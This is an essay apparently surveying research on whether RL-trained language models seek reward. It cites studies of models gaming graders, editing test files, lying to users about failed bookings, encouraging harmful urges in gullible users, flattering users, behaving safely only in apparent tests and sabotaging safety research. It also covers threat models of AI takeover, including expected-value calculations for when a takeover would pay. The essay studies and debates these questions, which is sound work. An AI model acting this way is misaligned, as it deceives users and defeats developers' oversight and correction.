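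The other possibility is that the model didn't learn what the fake documents said. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their recipe many times before it worked reliably, and they warn that finding nothing in a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the recipe was poor. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, by members of the same team, describes models that answered questions about the grader's preferences correctly but never thought of them while working on a harder task. With too little finetuning, the models forgot the documents, and with too much, they started producing documents in the middle of a test.

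The Olmo result counts against any claim that RL always makes models seek reward, but it does not refute the o3 study. Two days after the Olmo result appeared, Meinke (2026), who supervised the o3 study, wrote in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. Meinke was referring to leading commercial models, and cited an incident in which models hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. Meinke argued that training had surely never rewarded that act, so the models must have got there by pursuing a high score. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since a model that had merely learned to finish tasks by any means might have done the same. So far, the controlled evidence of a rise in reward-seeking during training comes from one run at one company and from two models that RL had taught to cheat.

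### Grader awareness inside Claude

Researchers can also look for thoughts about the grader in a model's internal activity, where they may appear even if the model never writes them down. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report published when the models were released, has a section on this. A reader quoted much of that section beneath *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a summary of the o3 study.

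In the quoted passages, Anthropic's researchers describe using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In some training environments, the tool often showed that the model was aware of being graded without saying so. This was much more common in programming environments where the grader was easy to exploit. Results from simpler detectors, called probes, broadly matched the tool's, but another standard technique found nothing. Most of the time the model seemed only to assume that somebody would grade its work, but in some cases the evidence suggested that it chose its actions to satisfy the grader it imagined. Højmark and colleagues add, from the same card, that unspoken reasoning about graders increased over Fable 5's training.

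Anthropic then tested whether this awareness affected the model's behaviour. Its researchers identified directions in the model's internal activity that corresponded to thinking about a grader, and pushed the activity the opposite way while the model worked. Three habits that graders probably encouraged became less frequent, and the model's reward fell. But the effects were "primarily superficial", concerning habits of style and presentation, some of which nobody would want anyway. The researchers saw no serious rise in misbehaviour when they suppressed the awareness.

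For the smile-trained assistant, the equivalent would be to suppress the thought that a camera is scoring people's expressions. If the assistant then used fewer exclamation marks but comforted the bereaved as well as before, that thought would explain some of its style but little of what it aims to do. Claude looks more like this than like the late o3 checkpoint, which changed its decision about keeping a promise. But the two results are hard to compare directly, because Anthropic suppressed a general awareness of grading, whereas the o3 study changed what the model thought the grader wanted. A model could lose its awareness of grading and still keep an honest habit that the grader had instilled.

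The representations of the grader were also less active when people used the model than in the training environments concerned. When Anthropic made those environments look more like ordinary use, some of the habits changed considerably although grader awareness fell only modestly, if at all, so something else must also influence them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), OpenAI's account of the o3 study, describes Anthropic's findings as evidence of grader awareness and not as direct measurements of reward-seeking. That seems right for the passive cases at least, because a model can be aware of a grader without aiming for a high score, just as students can know that their essays will be marked and still be interested in the subject.

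### Have Turner's predictions failed?

Turner predicted that standard RL will not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer, and that nobody will show one arising without the help of stereotypes about AI. We can check the new results against each of his conditions.

A result can refute the first prediction only if it comes from a peer-reviewed paper, a major laboratory's technical report or a credible replication. The o3 study, which OpenAI published with an outside research group, meets this requirement.

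The experiments on coding style don't test Turner's choice between reward and the task, because a program works equally well with either kind of quotation mark. The 87% rate of broken promises can't be held against his 70% threshold either, because the model believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, so breaking the promise served both. The opposite condition, in which the model believed the grader rewarded honesty, is closer to what Turner asks for. There the late checkpoint kept its promise in 91% of attempts, even though it needed the forbidden tool to finish. But an honest model would do the same, and the early checkpoint kept its promise in 76% of attempts. A model that answers 4 when asked for an odd number sacrifices the task more clearly, but on tests meant to bring out that sort of behaviour, the o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in at most 42% of attempts.

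The o3 results probably count as the product of standard RL. The checkpoints came from an ordinary run, and the documents the team later finetuned them on never showed a model pursuing reward. The version of gpt-oss-120b that the team trained to please the grader would not count, because it learned from examples of that behavior.

The last condition, an attempt to influence the reward signal itself, is harder to meet. A model that chooses loops to suit a grader doesn't alter the grader. Some o3 checkpoints searched for the grading program and read it, which is suspicious but doesn't alter it either. Redwood's models come closest, because they learned to edit the files that decided their reward. It is debatable whether this is tampering or an unusually blatant way of passing a test, as it was for the AI that overwrote its timer. These models also fall well short of 70%. When Højmark and colleagues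 retested them after the finetuning on documents, the Kimi model edited the test file in 13% of attempts and the gpt-oss-120b model in 2%. Denison's version of Claude did alter its reward code, but very rarely.

So the first prediction stands, and the second can't be refuted unless the first is. Refuting the second would also require reproducing the behaviour in a model that was never trained on text about AI, showing that it persists after stereotypes about badly behaved AIs are removed, or giving a credible analysis that traces it to RL alone. The o3 trend is relevant to the last option. All four checkpoints had the same pretraining, so something in the later training must have increased the gap. But RL might have done this by strengthening a stereotype learned in pretraining, and the study didn't include a model without such a stereotype.

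Turner's forecast has survived mainly because refuting it would require a model to both tamper and sacrifice the task. His broader picture, in which trained models mostly care about things other than reward, has held up less well. The late o3 checkpoint behaved as if a belief about its grader could override any attachment to honesty, to users or to its developers' wishes.

### An end or a means?

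The contrastive experiment can distinguish an assistant that wants its companion to be happy from one that serves the trainer, but it does not show why the second assistant serves the trainer. That assistant may value something like a high recorded number for its own sake, or it may only be protecting an unrelated plan, such as making paperclips.

The team acknowledges that all its results fit both models that seek reward as an end and models that seek it as a means. Its members think that today's models mostly please graders with no further motive, though this is a judgement, not a finding. They also suggest an experiment that would change what a model believes will happen if it displeases the grader, rather than what it believes the grader likes. Researchers could teach one copy of the assistant that the trainer's records determine how engineers will alter it, and another that nobody reads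 them. An assistant that valued a high score for its own sake would keep earning one in both cases, while one that was protecting a plan to make paperclips would stop trying to please the trainer if it believed nobody read the records.

### What safety training might change

The o3 checkpoints lacked the training that OpenAI gives its models before release, so the 87% figure doesn't describe the o3 that the public used. Safety training could weaken reward-seeking by making a model care more about honesty or about its developers' wishes. It could also leave reward-seeking intact and teach the model only that graders like honesty. An honest answer earns the same reward in either case, so rewarding honest answers doesn't directly favour the better motive.

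OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with safety training, but the original model still had an average gap of 33 points in the grader's favour on one coding style. However, *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* points out that finetuning on fake documents may itself undo some safety training, so the gap might have been smaller in the model as released. A more convincing experiment would insert the documents at the end of pretraining and then repeat all the later stages, which would be very expensive.

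A researcher who had studied o3's reasoning commented on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* that the biggest question is how much later training undoes and how much it only masks, apparently referring to reasoning about reward. The researcher said it is "definitely not completely undone". Measuring the same model with the contrastive method before and after safety training would help answer the question, provided the model absorbed the documents equally well both times.

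## If the AI does not want smiles, is the danger gone?

Even if an assistant wants neither smiles nor reward, it can still do terrible things that make people smile. Training only has to reinforce a harmful way of producing smiles, and it can do that even if the policy has no aims.

### Four routes to a forced smile

In the discussion beneath *Physics of RL*, Byrnes pointed out that whether an AI plans ahead is independent of whether it treats the process that assigns its reward as fixed or as a part of the world that it can change. Byrnes's example was the AI health coach, but the same four combinations apply to an AI trained on smiles.

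| | Treats the smile detector as fixed | Treats the smile detector as something it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead | Tells jokes until nobody can stop it, then paralyses people's faces into grins | Tells jokes until nobody can stop it, then sets its own reward and keeps people away from the computer |
| Doesn't plan ahead | Happens to pressure somebody into smiling, earns a reward, and slides into threats | Happens to alter a recorded score, earns a reward, and slides into controlling the record |

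Only the cases in the left-hand column involve anyone's face. In those on the right, the assistant fakes the record of smiles, though it may still hurt people who get in its way.

The unplanned slide into threats needs the fewest assumptions. Suppose the assistant normally tells jokes, but in 1% of conversations it adds "Come on, smile for me." Some people smile, so training makes the request more common. Once the request is normal, in 1% of conversations the assistant repeats it until the person gives in. Later it sometimes refuses to fix the printer until it gets a smile, and later still it threatens to lock the door. If each step is a 1% variation on the one before, an assistant that still only tells jokes has a one in 100 million chance of reaching threats in a single conversation. But if training makes each step normal before the next one appears, the assistant tries the next step after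 about 100 conversations on average, without needing to foresee where the steps lead.

Turner's account of reward is compatible with this story, since reward only strengthens what the assistant has just done. This route works only if each step earns more smiles than the last. If people scowl at being nagged, training will discourage nagging and the process will stop there. But an assistant that plans can skip the unrewarding step because it can predict the reward beyond it.

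### Models that learned whom to manipulate

In experiments, language models have begun such a slide. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on the approval of simulated users. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training. In each round, it talked with the simulated users and was then trained on the replies that had received the most and the least approval.

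Some simulated users asked a model to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. They tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted the error. The model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. Other users told a chatbot therapist that they longed to take drugs, steal or hurt somebody, and rated it well if it supported these urges. The model learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

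Few real people would reward a therapist for that, so Williams and colleagues described most of the users as independent and the rest as gullible or too dependent on the therapist. Even when only 2% were gullible, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful behaviour and to give everyone else appropriate advice. This strategy earns the most reward. If honest advice pleases 98 users out of 100 and encouragement pleases the other two, a model that is honest with everyone earns 98 good ratings, one that encourages everyone earns two, and one that tells the users apart earns 100.

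The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in standard safety examples made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data helped in some settings. But in the booking task, the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk people out of travelling, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after training, and showed none for the model that had learned to target 2% of users.

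We don't know whether these models wanted approval. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user. But training had not included written reasoning, and such reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply. The harm to users would have been the same whatever the model's motive.

All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that one of their four settings, in which users tried something harmful and enjoyed it, was unrealistic. But a milder version of the problem soon reached real users. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward signal based on users'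 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Most of its tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) tested loopholes that have nothing to do with pleasing people. It trained language models with RL in four kinds of environment, each with a flaw that nobody told the models to exploit. The models often exploited the flaws anyway. Depending on the environment, they learned to behave safely only in situations that looked like tests, overstate their confidence in their answers, copy text that raised an automatic score, or change an exposed score field. Their ordinary performance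 sometimes stayed the same or improved, so a developer who monitored only that would have missed the problem. The tricks carried over to other tasks only to a limited extent, but other models could learn them by training on the cheating model's output.

Given these results, a small-scale version of the scenario is quite likely whenever people reward a model for signs of satisfaction. The results provide much less evidence about whether an AI would paralyse people's faces, because none of the models could do anything of that kind.

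### "We do not know how to rule it out"

One respondent to Turner's August 2022 question told such stories as examples of outcomes that nobody knew how to rule out. The respondent wanted the field to find an argument that would rule them out, at least with high probability and under stated assumptions. Turner's forecast is not such an argument, because he too expected something to go wrong.

Being unable to rule out a disaster doesn't make it likely. We can't rule out many other strange outcomes either, including pleasant ones. Our ignorance justifies alarm only if we have a reason to think that most of the possible outcomes are bad.

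Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, give such a reason in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplements. In one supplement, they imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might end up liking smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from its owner, and most likely it would have many such preferences. These all lead to a red barn in training, but a much more intelligent AI with more control over its surroundings could satisfy them in ways that have nothing to do with barns.

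This is very close to Turner's picture of many values that accompanied reward in the past, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect a different outcome. According to *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, the AI will pursue something that looks pointless to us, and human extinction will be a side effect, because people would be in the way or made of useful material, and few goals require keeping them. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* compares people to cows, which would be far less numerous if we could make meat and milk without them.

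### From "unpredictable" to "bad"

The argument that most possible goals are bad for people is a counting argument. In the form that *Counting arguments in AI safety* sets out, many more goals would be fatal to us than would be compatible with our survival, so we should expect a fatal goal unless we have a strong reason to expect a compatible one. The conclusion therefore depends on whether training gives us such a reason.

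Counting possibilities can be a very misleading way to predict how a neural network will behave. Yudkowsky's black-and-white images can be classified in many ways that fit the labelled examples, and nearly all of those ways get about half of the remaining images wrong. Yet trained networks usually classify new images of a familiar kind correctly, because their inductive bias strongly favours some of the possibilities. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object to a related argument in Carlsmith's report on scheming. Carlsmith gives some weight to the idea that schemers could have many different goals while well-behaved AIs could have only a few.

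Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that they worry about unfamiliar cases. The agent that ran past the coin had also done well on everything that resembled its training. Moving the coin in a few training levels largely fixed that problem, but developers can't put a real opportunity to take over the world into training conversations; they can only simulate one. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Soares warns that if a theory about how an AI will behave when it has a real opportunity turns out to be wrong, nobody will be left to press thumbs-down and retrain it.

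A strange goal also has to be ambitious to be dangerous. Turner's agent that likes to look at a cube in a blue room from time to time has a goal nobody chose, but it could satisfy that goal easily. One of his respondents argued that most of the influences on an agent's decisions, once they form a coherent whole, would lead it to gather resources and take power away from people, because power helps with almost any aim. This argument is convincing for an aim such as making as many smiles as possible, but not for an assistant that tells a joke whenever somebody walks in, unless its habits first merge into a larger goal.

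An unpredictable collection of values might also include some concern for people. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* considers an AI that spends a millionth of its resources on "free people getting what they want". Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this would save us. The AI might grant every wish, including someone's wish to destroy humanity, or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms. Its other preferences might also lead it to alter people, much as we would like to remove parasites from nature. They think getting an AI to care in the right way is possible but requires hitting a small target.

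Their examples show that a little concern for people could go wrong, but not how often it would. A language model's training text contains a great deal about what people mean by freedom, and hardly any of it suggests a paradise for worms. Knowing what people mean makes it easier for training to reinforce the right kind of concern, although, as Bostrom stressed, an AI could know this without caring about it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI could in principle aim at whatever people are trying to achieve, so its makers wouldn't have to list every human value, but they don't believe that present methods can instil such an aim.

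In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu criticise Yudkowsky and Soares's book for supporting its central claim with an analogy to evolution instead of evidence. The book's supplement on the red barn does include an informal poll, which asked people whether they would pay a dollar for a million children around the world to be born with one of their chromosomes. That would be an enormous success in evolutionary terms, but about 49% of more than 1,500 respondents said no. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the poll too seriously, and it illustrates only that creatures can fail to want what selection favoured. Humans also ended up caring about one another, so the same analogy gives some hope that training can produce kindness. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, judged the book's thesis unproven, partly because nobody has settled how hard it is to align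 an AI.

### How much control does training give?

Belrose and Pope think AI is fairly easy to control. Their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control" put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, "a tail risk worth considering", according to Byrnes's reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. They argue that developers have far more control over a neural network than anyone has over an animal or another person. A dog trainer can only hand out treats and hope that the dog's brain changes in the right way, while a developer can use a procedure called gradient descent to calculate how every parameter in the network affects the training score and adjust them all. In a passage quoted in *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, they say that if an AI is secretly planning to kill you, "gradient descent will notice this" and make such planning less likely.

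Soares objected in his quick takes that there is a huge gap between having a network's parameters and understanding them. Pope answered that Soares had missed the point, because the argument doesn't depend on understanding the parameters. Pope is right, since the calculation works on every parameter whether or not anybody knows what that parameter does. Belrose added, in a comment on Byrnes's reply, that the argument applies to almost any AI that developers align by this kind of direct adjustment, not just to language models.

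But gradient descent acts directly on a secret plan only if the plan affects the training score. If an assistant is waiting for a chance to paralyse people and tells excellent jokes in the meantime, its plan doesn't reduce the smiles it gets, so training puts no direct pressure on the plan. The updates might still remove it indirectly, because a network that uses some of its capacity for an unused plan has less for jokes, but this is a much weaker form of control. And when a bad act raises the score, precise adjustment makes matters worse. Williams and colleagues adjusted their models' parameters directly, which is how the models became so good at picking out gullible users.

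Developers therefore have a powerful tool for producing whatever the score favours, and much depends on what they choose to score. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested what happens when the score favours good conduct (*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, 2026). They described 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction, and used a language model to write difficult conversations that called for these traits in 12 fields, from medicine to engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer. These conversations replaced 5% of the data in an otherwise ordinary RL run. A comparison model received the same amount of training on ordinary data alone.

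The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 separate tests, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on three. In another run, all the added conversations were about health, and that model still improved on 17 of 19 tests. One of those 17 used programming tasks that the model could pass only by cheating, and its score for avoiding the cheats rose from 14% to 40%.

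The researchers also used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions instead of the traits. This produced no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, whereas rewarding the traits improved results on seven. So good conduct spread because of what the researchers rewarded, and exposure to difficult conversations was not enough. A company that rewards smiles can't expect the same benefit just because its assistant talks with people about their troubles.

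Some of the improvement came with extra caution, as the model refused 2.7% of everyday requests, up from 1.5%. But it also did better on nearly all the tests when the researchers compared only answers in which neither model refused. A more serious doubt is whether the model became good or learned what graders like, since the late o3 checkpoint kept its promises mainly when it believed its grader rewarded honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues addressed part of this doubt by looking at the 16 tests that drew on data from real use. The trained model did better on 14 of them, but by only 3.6 points on average. That makes it less likely that the model behaved well only when it recognised a test, but it could still have been pleasing an imagined grader everywhere.

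Rewarding one kind of bad conduct can also lead to others. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), whose work Jagadeesh and colleagues describe, gave models knowledge of ways to cheat and then trained them by RL on tasks where cheating was possible. The models reliably learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training they began to misbehave in ways the tasks did not require, including trying to sabotage safety research. An assistant that earns smiles by lying about bookings might also become less trustworthy in general, even if it never cares about smiles.

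Whether cheating spreads to other bad behavior may depend partly on what the cheating means to the model. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a form of inoculation prompting reduced this spread. Developers tell the model during training to do the thing they don't want, so that doing it is no longer disobedience. They might tell the assistant in its prompt that any trick for getting a smile is allowed in this exercise. It might still learn the tricks, but it would have less reason to become an AI that deceives people without permission.

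Together, the two studies are evidence against the idea that training produces goals at random. In both, behaviour in new situations resembled what training had rewarded, whether that was good or bad. This supports Belrose and Pope's optimism about well-chosen rewards, but it also suggests that rewarding smiles without regard to how the assistant gets them is risky. Neither study tested a model that could escape human control.

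### Which motives would be most dangerous?

If an assistant does acquire motives, the danger depends heavily on which ones. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, Mallen compares several motives by when taking over the world would help the AI and how soon its developers would notice that something was wrong. An important term is "episode", the set of actions that share one reward. For the smile-trained assistant, an episode might be a single conversation.

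| Motive | When might a takeover pay? | Would developers notice early? |
|---|---|---|
| Habits that earn reward | Hardly ever, since the habits serve no larger aim | Often, if they check for cheating |
| Reward for the present action | Almost never, since one action is too little | Probably |
| Reward for the present episode | Only if the episode is long enough to finish a takeover | Probably |
| Influence over how the AI behaves in use | When it offers a surer way to keep that influence | Less easily |
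| A long-term aim, such as making paperclips | When it offers a better chance of achieving the aim | Least easily |

An assistant that wants reward for the present conversation is relatively easy to expose. Developers could put a copy in a sealed computer, give it full control over its own training, and truthfully tell it that it has this control. A reward-seeker should set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows that the company will then refuse to release it, because it doesn't care about later conversations. The test may fail if the assistant doesn't believe the offer. An assistant that wants lasting influence has a good reason to turn the offer down so that it looks trustworthy.

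Reward-seekers might also be useful as guards. Suppose one copy of the assistant watches another for signs of misconduct and earns reward for accurate reports. A reward-seeking copy gains nothing from protecting the other, so it should report the misconduct, at least until the misconduct becomes too subtle for people to confirm. A schemer might keep quiet instead, because both copies want the same future.

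Mallen warns that developers could turn a visible problem into a hidden one. If they notice that the assistant seizes its reward in tests and train it not to, they may get an assistant with better motives, one that has learned to distrust tests, or one that gives up reward now to keep its influence later.

The danger from an AI that really did want smiles would depend on how many it wanted and for how long. An AI that wants only the person in front of it to smile before the conversation ends has no use for vast resources, but one that wants as many smiles as possible for as long as possible has as much reason to take over as an AI that wants paperclips.

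### Can an AI have enough reward?

Mallen argues in *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* that developers should give an AI some of the things it wants, and compares those wants to hunger. Evolution gave people a strong desire for food that has little to do with morality. Most people would steal before they starved, but a hungry person can be decent as long as there is an honest way to eat. Similarly, an AI that wants a high score might do no harm if it could get one without cheating, and a high score costs a company almost nothing.

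In one version, the company promises the assistant a reward of 1 for every conversation, whether or not anybody smiles, unless it catches the assistant undermining human control. A small bonus for good work gives the assistant a reason to keep trying. Suppose the assistant values the promised reward at 99% of the best it could hope for, is 95% confident that the company will keep its promise, and gets nothing if a takeover fails. Then it should attempt a takeover only if it thinks the chance of success is above 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94%. Without the promise, a much smaller chance might be enough.

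Mallen applies this to the AI in Cotra's story about playing the training game. The developers penalise the AI whenever they catch it in a small deception, which teaches it to deceive them more carefully, until it is strong enough to take over. If they had satisfied its desire for reward at the start, it would have had much less reason to deceive them. Any genuine wish to be helpful might also have had more influence over its work.

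This works only for wants that are bounded and that developers can satisfy. A desire for reward on the present task qualifies, but a desire to control the versions of the AI that do a company's most important work does not, because granting it means handing over control. A desire for reward as a means to long-term power doesn't qualify either. Satisfying the easier wants could even make such an AI more dangerous, since it would then focus entirely on the harder ones. Developers also have to find out what the AI wants. When Mallen tried the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, the model mostly denied having any preferences.

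People who expect an AI to seize the source of its reward usually have a different kind of want in mind. Suppose an assistant adds up its reward over the next million days and expects the company to give it 1 a day for only the first 1,000. Cooperating is worth 1,000. A takeover with a 10% chance of securing the reward for all million days is worth 100,000. The company could avoid this by promising to give the reward forever, but the assistant would have to believe that the company and its successors would never break the promise. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne describe this kind of agent, for which even a slightly safer supply of reward is worth a great deal.

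Byrnes expects something similar from a future AI that learns roughly as a human brain does. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he calls it a "ruthless sociopath AI" that would by default pursue its reward function, or something vaguely related to it, with no concern for human welfare. People in its way would be in about as much danger whether it wanted smiles or the number that represented them.

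Mallen doesn't claim that satisfying an AI's wants would work forever. A far more powerful AI might be 99.9% sure it could take over and only 95% sure the company would keep its promise. Even an assistant that wanted only a reward of 1 for the present conversation would then have a better chance of getting it by taking control of the reward.
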